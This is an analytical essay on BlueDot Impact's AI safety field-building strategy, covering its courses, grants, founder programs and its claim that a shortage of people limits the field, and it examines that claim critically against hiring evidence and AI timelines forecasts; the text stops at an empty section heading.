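# BlueDot Impact's theory of change for AI safety field-building

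## BlueDot Impact and how its courses are meant to lead to work on AI safety

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that recruits and prepares people for work on AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm), AI governance (the laws and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use those systems) and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, including engineered ones). It runs free online courses and in-person programs and gives grants. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, became an organisation in 2022 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. In November 2026, its *About us* page listed over 10,000 people trained, 20 staff, $71 million raised and $12.6 million in grants, with a plan to grow to 50 staff within 12 months.

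These are BlueDot's own numbers, and "trained" is imprecise. The timeline on the same page lists 400 participants in the first AI safety course of 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, but BlueDot's impact report for 2023 counts over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. The timeline may leave some courses out. Either way, these figures count people who took a course, which is several steps before the outcome BlueDot wants.

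Those steps make up BlueDot's theory of change, its account of how it expects its activities to lead to the outcome it wants, a safe transition to transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. BlueDot mostly pursues this outcome through field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or coordination of the people who work on it directly. BlueDot focuses on newcomers, while some other organisations also support people already in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects*, for example, include both educational material for newcomers and research infrastructure for people already in the field.

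### Find, equip, connect

The 2022 launch post, *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, described the organisation's purpose as getting more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way". The impact report for 2023 listed the steps for doing this: find great people, motivate and equip them, then connect them to opportunities.

BlueDot Impact wrote that it succeeds by identifying people who could have a "massive impact". It guessed that such people already have demanding jobs, so in 2023 all its courses were part-time, at about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 65 hours in total. It now advertises shorter courses of 25 to 40 hours in total, spread over several weeks or packed into one. Shorter courses are easier for busy professionals to commit to, but they leave less time for teaching.

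All this assumes that the right people hear about the courses and that BlueDot can recognise them when they apply. At the start of 2023 it did no marketing and relied on word of mouth, which tends to reach the friends of people who already care about the subject. Some of them would have gone into AI safety anyway, so enrolling them makes a course look more effective than it is. A free course that is easy to join also attracts curious people who aren't considering changing jobs. This does no harm, but the 10,000 figure includes them.

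According to BlueDot Impact, participants read for two to three hours a week and then meet online for two hours in a group of about eight with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up confusions and argue out disagreements. It also gives participants a reason to do the reading, since the others will notice if they have not, and introduces them to possible colleagues. Most people start with a course on AGI strategy (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Those who can code may go on to a 30-hour project sprint, in which they make a small research or engineering contribution with weekly mentoring from an expert.

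This step assumes that people who work through the arguments become both persuaded and more capable. But BlueDot says it wants students to evaluate the arguments for why a topic matters, and a fair evaluation will leave some of them unconvinced. Others will be convinced but still not ready for a job. Even the longest course takes no more hours than an ordinary working week, which is enough to learn the vocabulary and the main disputes but far too little to train a researcher.

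In early 2023, BlueDot did not track attendance and could not tell whether students were doing the reading. The impact report calls that February's project sprints "totally unstructured and not helpful". By the end of the year, BlueDot had built software that recorded attendance and let students tick off readings, and it rated the October sprints much higher. It then hired teaching fellows to lead five to ten cohorts each, partly to improve the discussions. These changes improved how the course was run, but attendance records are weak evidence of what students learned.

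The last step was the least developed in 2023. At the end of a course, BlueDot encouraged students to consider what they might do next, and it worked with recruiters at partner organisations to find promising candidates among its alumni. The value of the earlier steps depends on this one, as BlueDot acknowledged: "The course's impact relies on alumni taking action". Referrals help if suitable jobs exist and employers are short of good candidates. If an employer already has many strong applicants, a referral mostly changes who gets the job. If the employer wants two years of experience, motivation won't make up for a graduate's lack of it. BlueDot now says that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course.

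### Money, and time in a room

BlueDot Impact had trained some 7,000 people when it wrote in a recruitment notice that "training alone isn't enough". It added mostly money. Its *Grants* page gives totals and counts for four kinds of grant, which differ in average size.

| Grant | What it pays for | Size | Awarded so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | A project, an event or a test of an idea | Up to $20,000 | $4.3M in 1,359 grants | about $3,200 |
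| Career transition | A full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3M in 84 grants | about $63,000 |
| Media | Journalists, writers and creators who cover these risks | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 in 11 grants | about $73,000 |
| Seed | The first 6–12 months of a new project or organisation | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5M in 19 grants | about $79,000 |

(The totals come to about $11.9 million, a little under the $12.6 million on the About page.)

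Most of these grants address a specific gap in the third step. A rapid grant lets a graduate with no track record produce something to show an employer. A career transition grant supports someone during the months between leaving one job and finding another. Seed grants help create new employers.

Applicants for any of the four need neither a BlueDot course nor a fixed career plan. The grants are therefore as much a separate way into the field as a continuation of the courses, which makes it harder to credit the courses with what grant recipients go on to do. Much of the money is also very recent. According to the title of a post from April or earlier, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), BlueDot had given out $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that. By November the total was $4.3 million.

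The in-person programs respond to a different weakness, which is that people can finish a course knowing a good deal and still have no idea what they personally should do. BlueDot says they lack "context". Someone who has learned what interpretability research is (the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI model) may still need help judging whether it matters more than, say, export controls on chips, who is already doing it, whether those people are any good, and where their own skills would make the most difference.

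Context Week, a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026, was an attempt to do this deliberately. According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* page, the 24 participants included people exploring AI safety and people already working in it. They read primary sources and debated positions assigned by the organisers, so some had to defend views they did not hold. They wrote about futures they would want, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI and discussed the organisations in the field. Each then drafted a career memo with options, open questions and next steps, and got feedback on it. Ordinary courses lack this memo, in which participants had to turn a general view of the problem into a decision about their own next year. It takes much longer to find out whether that decision was good, and participants may not follow a plan written at the end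 of an intense week once they return home.

BlueDot has since built a longer version, the Deep Field Fellowship, for people who have already decided to work on making AI go well. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page advertises eight full-time weeks in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food covered. Unlike the courses, the fellowship can't be done alongside a demanding job, so BlueDot has set aside its 2023 assumption about busy people, at least for those it most wants to move into AI safety work.

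### Scoping a problem before recruiting for it

In the 2023 model people come first and opportunities last. BlueDot started to turn this around in 2025, when it planned a new set of courses after interviewing more than 50 experts. BlueDot Impact organised the plan around defence-in-depth, the principle of protecting against a danger with several independent layers, so that when one fails others still hold. It named five layers for AI:

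- preventing the training of dangerous models, for instance through treaties or controls on computing power
- detecting dangerous capabilities
- constraining what a dangerous model can do
- withstanding the attacks that get through
- adapting society to what remains

Each layer needs its own specialists, from treaty negotiators to crisis responders. The staff who designed the courses were therefore meant to identify gaps in their area, recruit and train people who could fill them, and place those people in jobs. The 2023 version did not include identifying gaps.

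The startup studio takes the same idea further. BlueDot's earlier experiment with founders paired the AGI strategy course with a $1 million fund. It drew 15 founders who had each previously raised at least $1 million, and BlueDot granted $130,000 for work on a risk engine for AI insurance and on cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. According to BlueDot, this format suited founders who already had relevant expertise and their own idea. However, it leaves important problems unsolved if no founder brings them. For the studio, BlueDot therefore chose and studied the problem first, then looked for someone to solve it.

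It started with stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. BlueDot's reasoning begins with a scenario in which an attacker releases ten pathogens at once, each about as contagious as COVID-19 and each killing a fifth of those it infects. Governments order lockdowns, which hold only as long as food, water and energy keep reaching people's homes. If the workers who supply them expect to catch the disease and kill their families, they will stay away, supplies will stop, people will go out, and the lockdown will collapse. Good respirators for those workers would prevent this. But by BlueDot's figures, the United States has enough N95 masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. BlueDot favours reusable rubber half-masks, whose filters last 6 to 12 months and which cost less than disposable masks over several months of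 use.

BlueDot spent three weeks researching this problem and interviewed more than 50 experts. It found fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time, and thought solving it for North America could cost between $1 billion and $20 billion. That range is too wide to be much use as a budget, and the scenario's death toll (BlueDot suggests 30% or more of the population, with a question mark) is a guess. But recruiting people can be justified without exact figures, as long as the stockpile is worth having and hardly anyone is building it.

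The scoping let BlueDot make an entrepreneur a more specific offer than a general case that biosecurity matters. It could describe a particular threat, explain why the problem needed someone with manufacturing experience, say who might pay, and name the experts it would introduce. Funding was the weakest part of this offer. BlueDot thought philanthropy was the most likely source, and had yet to test the alternatives of government purchasing or some form of pandemic insurance for critical industries. It was also still looking for the entrepreneur, and described the search as a test of whether such people would work on biodefence at all. In October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle still held in *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026), on BlueDot's blog, that the interventions against engineered pathogens exist but lack teams to deploy them.

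BlueDot has turned this kind of scoping into a general method in *A playbook for field strategy*, which starts from the complaint that planning for a whole field is "nobody's job", because most people think about their own role or organisation. Whoever takes on the planning reads the main literature, aims for 50 calls with experts in the first 50 days and asks each expert for introductions to others. Meanwhile they keep revising a document that experts can comment on. It must cover what the problem is, what success would look like in five to ten years, where things stand, what the biggest obstacle is, how to get past it and what should happen in the next 6 to 12 months. The usual mistake, according to BlueDot, is to jump from the picture of success to a list of tasks without asking why the field is not succeeding already.

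BlueDot has drafted such strategies for disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders of synthetic DNA and detecting pandemics early, and it uses them to decide where to direct its best people and which projects to help launch. This makes mistakes more serious, because misdiagnosing one obstacle could misdirect all of its most able graduates, whereas the mistakes of a thousand graduates choosing their own directions would partly cancel out. The playbook acknowledges that experts disagree because their values and their pictures of the world differ, and that averaging their opinions can produce "a vague mush". Its remedy is to let experts argue in the comments on the draft, which will catch factual errors but probably not a blind spot that all the experts share.

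### Owners instead of vacancies

On 12 September 2026 BlueDot Impact published *What we're building at BlueDot*, by its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, with the subtitle "The most important problems still need owners". BlueDot's *About this blog* page describes its strategy as making sure that the most important problems in AI safety and biosecurity have capable owners. BlueDot advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve, not from the jobs that are open. It had trained about 10,000 people by the time the post appeared, but the word "still" in the subtitle suggests it did not think this had put enough of them in charge of the problems.

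A problem owner takes responsibility for getting a particular problem solved, and the protective-equipment project shows how that differs from filling a vacancy. When BlueDot surveyed the field, a nonprofit called Blueprint Biosecurity had about two people researching the best equipment to stockpile and lobbying government to buy it. A third employee could do the job superbly and there might still be no stockpile, because the job would not include manufacturing or distribution. An owner would be responsible for the stockpile itself, which would involve finding out what is missing, raising the money, hiring people, and dropping the original plan if it did not work.

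If a candidate turns down a job, the employer can usually hire someone else, so the gain from any one hire is the difference between that person and the runner-up. There may be no runner-up for a problem that nobody has taken on. This is the best argument for BlueDot's change of emphasis. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* page makes a bolder version of it, that an organisation can have "orders of magnitude" more impact than one person doing direct work. That is true, but many new organisations close without having achieved much, and a fair comparison would have to average over those too.

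BlueDot sought serial entrepreneurs for the studio, reasoning that past success best predicts future success. That may well be true for companies with customers, but it is less clear for a stockpile that nobody has yet agreed to pay for, where the hard part could be persuading a government department.

Other people in the field describe the same shortage. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, whose list includes protective-equipment stockpiles, says biosecurity is especially short of people who can "truly own crucial projects". MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* page says AI safety has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and that money is arriving faster than organisations can use it. MATS trains AI safety researchers, so it is close to hiring in the field. Its view is not quite independent of BlueDot, though, because MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*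 page lists BlueDot's chief executive as a mentor for its founding and field-building track.

BlueDot tries to produce owners through Incubator Week. Pairs of potential co-founders spend five days in San Francisco working on a real problem, with expenses paid. They work out how a particular harm could come about, test possible responses with experts, and can then pitch for up to $200,000, which BlueDot says it can pay within two weeks. Past rounds had 50 participants, and BlueDot reports that they have raised over $10 million from outside funders. Outside funding is a better sign than BlueDot's own grants because somebody else had to be convinced, but a single team could account for most of it.

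The week is for people who already work in or near AI safety, biosecurity or a similar field, and who would leave their current work if the week went well. So a new founder often does not add anyone to the field. An existing organisation loses an employee, and a new one may be created. BlueDot's answer is that people should leave only when founding an organisation would do more good than their present job, which is easiest to establish when someone else could take over that job. The new organisation also needs staff. Besides entrepreneurs, BlueDot's studio was looking for "motivated generalists" to join as early employees and for experts to advise them, roles that a graduate of a 30-hour course might fill.

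## Why BlueDot says people are the bottleneck

BlueDot's courses, grants and search for founders all rest on the claim that a shortage of suitable people limits progress in AI safety more than a shortage of money or ideas does. On 20 October 2026, BlueDot published a long interview with Dewi Erwan on this theme, introducing it with Erwan's estimate that "something like two to three thousand people" work full-time on trying to make AI go well.

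A small field isn't necessarily too small. Few people restore pipe organs, and that may be enough. To conclude that recruiting is among the best things anyone can do for AI safety, BlueDot needs five claims, which its posts make or assume in different places:

1. How the transition to transformative AI goes depends on work done in the next few years.
2. A shortage of people holds that work back more than a shortage of money, ideas or political will.
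3. Suitable people exist outside the field, and they mainly lack context and support.
4. They can move into the field in time to matter.
5. Adding them does more good than harm.

Many people in the field agree about the urgency. One reason, according to Tom Reed's summary of a 2026 interview with the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, is that a serious enough failure of alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) may be irreversible, whereas developers who train a weak model notice and try again. In biosecurity, *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk* predicts that AI advances will help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Someone who expects transformative AI to take several decades could accept both points and still leave recruiting to universities, which would have time to train a generation of specialists.

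### From 2,000 people to 100,000

In its post on the startup studio, BlueDot Impact wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that this number "needs to increase to 100,000 by 2030 to prevent worst-case scenarios". The post is undated but seems to come from late 2025.

That is a 50-fold rise. To achieve it in five years, the field would have to grow about 2.2-fold every year, reaching roughly 4,400 people after the first. Erwan's estimate, made about a year after the post, has a midpoint of 2,500. The starting figure and Erwan's estimate are both rough and may not count quite the same people, but they suggest the field grew by about a quarter in a year when the plan required it to more than double. Reaching 100,000 by the end of 2030 would now take growth of about 2.4-fold a year.

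BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates have found roles. At that rate, supplying all 98,000 extra people through courses would take 392,000 graduates, about 39 times as many people as BlueDot has trained since 2022. Replacing people who leave would take more. BlueDot doesn't say that it would train them all, and companies, governments and universities would presumably do much of the training. Still, no course provider could get close to this target just by running more courses.

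BlueDot does not explain in its post how it arrived at the figure of 100,000, and it does not seem to have done so elsewhere. That is about as many people as a very large state project employs. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and the Apollo programme around 400,000. But most of those people built plants, ran machinery or made parts to a design somebody else had worked out. AI safety has no such design yet, so it is unclear what most of the 100,000 would do.

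To derive the figure properly, BlueDot would need to estimate how many negotiators, evaluators or mask-makers each layer of its defence-in-depth plan requires, and explain what would go wrong with half as many. Without this, the figure shows little more than that BlueDot wants the field to be far larger.

### Money, ideas and political will

METR's difficulty hiring is some of the best evidence that people are scarcer than money in AI safety. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what new AI models can do and what risks they pose. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise enough money to become many times larger, but that the supply of talent limited its growth. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of that interview, METR had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

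METR still has vacancies despite offering half a million dollars in pay, so it isn't short of money in the usual sense. But it wants many of the same people as the AI companies, which pay very well, and most safety organisations can't match the pay at either. In 2026 BlueDot talked to hiring managers at organisations with fewer than 50 staff, whose salaries could not compete with those of big technology companies. More money would presumably bring these employers more people, so their shortage of people is partly a shortage of money.

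Money is also easier to find for new organisations than it used to be. In *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a recruitment notice, the AI governance research organisation GovAI offers founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding. GovAI says there are too few organisations to do all the important work, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever before. This supports BlueDot's view that people are the bottleneck, though GovAI is describing a shortage of founders specifically.

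This abundance could end quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funding would be. Chen suspected that several of the main funders hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter quoted the AI model Claude's estimate of a 10% chance, but would have guessed higher. If a crash happened, safety organisations would have to lay off people they had just recruited. Another comment was that money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would slow down too.

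People may well be scarcer than money today, but money could become the bottleneck long before the field reaches BlueDot's target. If each person costs $100,000 a year, including an office and computing, a field of 2,500 people costs $250 million a year and a field of 100,000 costs $10 billion.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind in 2026, reports that the difficulty on Shah's safety team used to be working out the ideal approach and is now getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. Shah therefore wants implementers as well as researchers. This fits BlueDot's claim that the bottleneck is people rather than ideas, but a newcomer who has just learned the main arguments about AI risk can't yet get a reluctant product team to change its plans.

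Political will is the more serious alternative candidate for the bottleneck. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) argued that more people than ever want to do AI safety research and that political will and market incentives are now the bottleneck. According to Reed's summary, Irving thought that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier AI substantially. If so, the size of the field matters much less than whether anyone in it can influence those leaders.

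BlueDot could reply that political will also comes from people, since someone has to draft the treaty, work out how to verify it and explain it to a minister. Irving would agree at least in part, and wants safety talent to move into government. Hernandez's own remedy was training too. The five-day bootcamp taught 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals, most of them new to AI safety, how frontier AI works. It was meant to help them write tighter contracts and question AI suppliers harder. But they were expected to return to their existing jobs, so a count of full-time AI safety workers would leave them out and, if Hernandez is right, miss some of the people who matter most.

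### Many applicants and empty posts

BlueDot's case for recruiting outsiders depends on what they lack, and its 2026 *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls context the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field. BlueDot interviewed hiring managers at more than ten organisations in technical research, policy and communications. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can own and lead work with little supervision.

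BlueDot turned the interviews into composite profiles. One is an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague who is stuck. Another is a research lead with publications, collaborators and a sense of which questions are worth asking. A third is a policy lead who has worked directly with government. Since few people have five years in AI safety, employers will accept a strong record on similar work elsewhere.

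People like this exist outside the field. A senior engineer who has never thought about AI risk, for example, may lack only context. A recent graduate who has read about little else has the context but has never led a project. BlueDot Impact ends its post by recommending its 30-hour course, which it says employers treat as a strong signal of motivation. That signal helps the engineer much more than the graduate, who is already clearly motivated.

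The experience of senior professionals trying to enter the field is a harder test of the claim that people are the bottleneck. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals making the move, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and seven people on the hiring side. Most of the professionals had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post open than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

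Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so the sample probably leans towards people with complaints. Some employers also had good reason to be careful, because candidates with impressive CVs had done badly when given real work. But lack of context doesn't seem to have been the applicants' only obstacle. Three organisations admitted that they had trouble reading credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the community more than professional competence. Seven of the 18 had at some point found the effort unsustainable.

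By 2023, people were already complaining that good applicants outnumbered jobs in AI safety. Funding had fallen after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and new safety organisations were rejecting people they thought could contribute within months. The proposed remedy was to start more organisations, where people could also learn to lead and mentor. BlueDot now does something similar with its grants and startup studio.

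Mentors are harder to produce. Newcomers take up senior colleagues' time before they save any, which is one reason small organisations prefer people who can work alone. Fast growth makes this worse. If a field grows 2.2-fold in a year, every ten people at the start of the year have twelve newcomers to absorb by the end. More than half of the workforce then has less than a year's experience. Recruiting beginners at the speed BlueDot's target implies would therefore use up the time of the people who are already hardest to find.

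BlueDot Impact seems to have noticed this, since it wanted serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent for its startup studio. In a 2026 MATS mentoring stream, Erwan suggests winning over elite military units, product managers at fast-growing startups and winners of mathematics olympiads. The soldiers and product managers fit the hiring managers' description fairly well, but the olympiad winners, though extremely able, are mostly too young to have run anything.

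BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* says the field's biggest talent bottleneck "right now" is generalists, meaning programme managers, operators, chiefs of staff, fieldbuilders and founders. According to BlueDot, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract only a few. This is partly because there are far fewer training programmes for people outside research. AI safety's research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about as many people as BlueDot thought worked in the whole field a year earlier.

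AI safety organisations can mostly hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. But someone who decides which researchers to support, or which projects to drop, needs to understand the field well. BlueDot's diagnosis of missing context is most convincing for these roles, because an experienced programme manager already has skills that take ten years to acquire and lacks knowledge that might take some months. However, several of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* came from operations, communications and similar work, and employers still did not know what to do with them.

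If the right people are this scarce, finding them could be more valuable than doing the work oneself. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact published a post by Chris Strahle titled "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent". A researcher who stops doing research and brings in two equally good researchers gives the field a net gain of one, but only if the recruits are as good and would not have come anyway. If they are beginners, they need mentoring, and the field has lost an experienced researcher who might have provided it.

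### Whether they would arrive in time

Someone who starts a six-week course in January 2027 and finds a job within six months of finishing would begin work by about September. A slow hiring process could push that into 2028. They would then need time to become useful, which for a researcher may be a year or more.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the group is right, 2030 is the wrong year to plan for, and many researchers who start training now will finish at about the time AI can do their work. AI might even take over safety research early, because much of that research is running experiments on computers.

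Shah is less pessimistic about the time available. According to Wiblin, Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, which implies that years rather than months would pass between the first automation of research and a full explosion in AI capabilities. That would give people who enter the field in 2027 or 2028 time to contribute. Somebody would still have to decide what the automated researchers work on and whether to believe their results, though beginners are not the obvious choice for that job.

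Short timelines do less to weaken the case for recruiting people who already have the skills. A former civil servant who moves to an AI safety office doesn't need three years of training, and an entrepreneur with a factory can start making respirators once someone agrees to pay. AI may help with both jobs, but it will probably take longer to replace a person whom ministers trust, or to produce a warehouse full of masks, than to automate research. The sooner one expects automated research, the stronger the case for recruiting experienced people rather than students, and for work in government, companies and manufacturing rather than in research.

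### Recruits who help to build AGI

A course that explains how powerful AGI could become may also make people want to build it. BlueDot cannot easily separate encouraging safety work from encouraging AGI development, because some of the best-known safety jobs are at the companies developing AGI. On its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact names Anthropic and Google DeepMind first among the places where its alumni work. Those companies employ people to make models both safer and more capable, so we can't tell from an employer's name which kind of work a graduate went into.

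The damage depends on what these graduates would have done otherwise. A machine-learning engineer who already wanted to join an AI company would probably have done so without a free course, and the course may have made them more careful. 金融界 reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control it. So people can work at such a company and still take the risks seriously, and Shah's team shows that safety work there can need more people.

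The course could do harm if someone who had never considered AI gets excited about it in week two and ends up training larger models. One more engineer makes less difference to a big AI company than one more good person makes to a field of 2,500, so BlueDot can still do more good than harm if some graduates take this path. How many would be too many depends on how many graduates actually do safety work because of the course, and on how much an extra engineer speeds up AGI. BlueDot could begin to measure this by reporting what work its alumni do, as well as who employs them.

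Recruiting also burdens the people recruited. At least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to move into the field while supporting families. In an illustrative calculation from the same interviews, 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, and 1,996 of those 2,000 hours lead to nothing for the applicants. Telling the public that AI safety needs everyone increases the time spent on unsuccessful applications without filling the post.

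BlueDot therefore has a much stronger case that the field lacks particular kinds of people than that it lacks people overall. Employers are short of both research leads and generalists who can run a project, a team or an organisation with little supervision and who understand the field well enough to make sensible choices. The evidence does not show a general shortage of people who want to work on AI safety, or that 98,000 more of them would find useful work. A public count of vacancies by role and seniority, with the time each had stayed open, would show which posts are hard to fill. Two people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* independently asked for something similar, a public map of the skills the field has and lacks.

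## How the intended audience widened beyond effective altruism

BlueDot's first course came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA was also an early source of people and money for AI safety. BlueDot has since described its audience much more broadly, and it now wants experienced managers, officials and engineers, many of whom have probably never been involved with EA. It does not seem to have published a statement about moving away from EA, so readers have to infer the shift from how it describes its audience.

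BlueDot could start calling its audience "professionals" and still enrol mostly EA members. Even if it enrolled professionals from outside EA, it could still depend on EA funding and on employers who prefer people from EA circles.

### From EA Cambridge to "decision-makers"

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a paper-reading group. Newcomers could not follow and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, offered to put together a curriculum. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective-altruism group, organised the course. They tried it on ten leaders of AI safety groups in early 2021 and opened a second round online that summer. About 260 people applied and 168 got places.

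EA Cambridge advertised the summer course on AI safety and EA mailing lists and modelled it on an existing EA seminar programme. The 83 participants who filled in the exit survey had a median age of 24. On average, they recalled giving themselves a 57.5% chance of a career in AI safety before the course began.

BlueDot Impact's 2022 launch post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and, although it does not mention EA, it uses terms familiar to the forum's readers. BlueDot Impact offered to help people pursue "high-impact careers" on some of the "world's most pressing problems". The founding team had also run a course on alternative proteins, a common EA interest that has little to do with AI. In the comments, BlueDot Impact described itself as an "education-y project" with courses on many global problems. Its intended audience was people with useful skills who already wanted to work on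 such problems and needed support to change careers.

A year later, BlueDot Impact had shifted its emphasis to people with power. In its report for 2023, it wanted "decision-makers" to be equipped to make new technologies benefit everyone. It had run a pilot course on pandemics for 100 medical, public health and synthetic biology professionals, and was providing training materials for British policymakers. In 2024 it asked donors for $5 million to train thousands of the "world's most influential decision-makers". It argued that nobody has both the ability and the incentive to steer powerful technologies. In its view, governments pay too little to attract the best people and hardly train their staff, while technology companies attract very able people but race each other.

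A minister's adviser can apply what they learn from a course in their current job, whereas a graduate who wants a high-impact career has to find one first. The new audience was also narrower in one sense, because there are far fewer influential decision-makers than people who want more meaningful work.

BlueDot dropped the old vocabulary gradually. At EAGxVirtual 2024, an online EA conference, it exhibited under the heading "Effective Altruism Infrastructure". In its entry, it already called for a more capable "workforce" to steer new technologies, but it still promised to help people towards a "high-impact career".

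### An "entire defensive workforce"

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding, maths and general reasoning surprised experts. BlueDot Impact concluded in its 2025 course plan that progress would not slow down and that its courses did not cover enough of what was coming. In interviews for the plan, it asked experts how soon dangerous AI might arrive and how much it would cost to control. It also asked how fast the technology would spread to bad actors, whether it would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

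The experts recommended very different strategies. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over the training and use of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to let many parties train AI as society became more resilient. BlueDot adopted defence-in-depth instead of choosing between them, because nobody knows which safeguards will work, and it listed the people each layer would need.

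| Layer | Examples of the work | People BlueDot wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Control of computing power, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Tests of what models can do, interpretability, audits | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Alignment and control techniques, resistance to jailbreaks | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (who attack systems to find weaknesses) |
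| Withstand | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Economic policy, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

BlueDot wrote that the field needed "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". One of the seven main weeks in the 2021 curriculum covered governance and most of the others covered alignment, so it had little to offer an economist or a crisis responder.

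Defence-in-depth also gives a reason to recruit outside a single community, though BlueDot does not state it explicitly in the plan. Suppose each of the five layers misses one threat in five. If they fail independently, only about one threat in 3,000 gets through all of them (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). But if the people who built the layers all overlooked the same one threat in twenty, at least one in twenty gets through. People who have read the same books and go to the same conferences are more likely to overlook the same thing. Sending every recruit through the same introductory course slightly reduces the benefit of recruiting more widely.

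The plan is weaker as evidence of a shortage. Cybersecurity is already a large profession, and BlueDot does not show why companies and governments would not hire the specialists they need anyway. The layers can also conflict. Central control of AI training might stop a terrorist from building a dangerous model, but it would also create the concentration of power that some of the experts feared most. BlueDot says the debate should be about how thick each layer is, but thickening this one could make things worse.

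By late 2025 BlueDot Impact was calling itself a nonprofit "building the workforce that protects humanity", and in November 2026 it gave this as its mission. Its account of its origins had also become less specific. On a job board outside EA, it says that "a handful of us at Cambridge" wanted to work on AI safety and could not find where to start, but it doesn't mention EA Cambridge. This may just be for brevity, since a civil servant looking for a job has little use for the name of a student group. BlueDot may also have wanted to avoid the bad publicity EA got after the collapse of FTX, whose founder was one of EA's best-known donors. BlueDot does not seem to have given a reason.

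### A negotiator, an engineer and a pet-resort owner

A treaty negotiator already knows how to draft terms that rivals will sign, but lacks knowledge of AI, such as which chips matter and what an inspector could check. BlueDot Impact's 25-hour governance course, intended partly for "policy professionals adding AI expertise", could be enough to get them started. But few governments are likely to need a full-time negotiator of AI treaties yet, so this person may be most useful staying at the foreign ministry until one does. In 2024, BlueDot would have counted that as a success, but it now aims to support people to work full-time on the most important problems, which the negotiator would hardly be doing.

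A cybersecurity engineer might need even less teaching. Protecting a water company from AI-assisted attacks is mostly ordinary network security, and the engineer can do it well without believing that AI threatens humanity. The 2025 plan included a track for such engineers called Defensive Engineering, but by July 2026 BlueDot's course list had nothing specifically on cybersecurity. The engineer could take the AGI strategy course, which is open to all backgrounds, but would have to work out alone how it applied to a water company.

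David Conrad came to AI policy from far outside the field. In the BlueDot Impact podcast episode *AI Safety Needs More Generalists*, Conrad describes going from running a nationwide chain of premium pet resorts to working at Talos, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe and places them in those jobs. Conrad had no technical background and found it hard to get meaningful policy work, but mentors, courses and other people in the field helped.

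However, Conrad chose field-building over direct policy work. That may well be the best role for someone who can run a business, but if too many newcomers recruit other newcomers, the field will grow much faster than its output. BlueDot also picked Conrad for its podcast, and it is unlikely to feature people who tried a similar move and gave up.

### Who enrols

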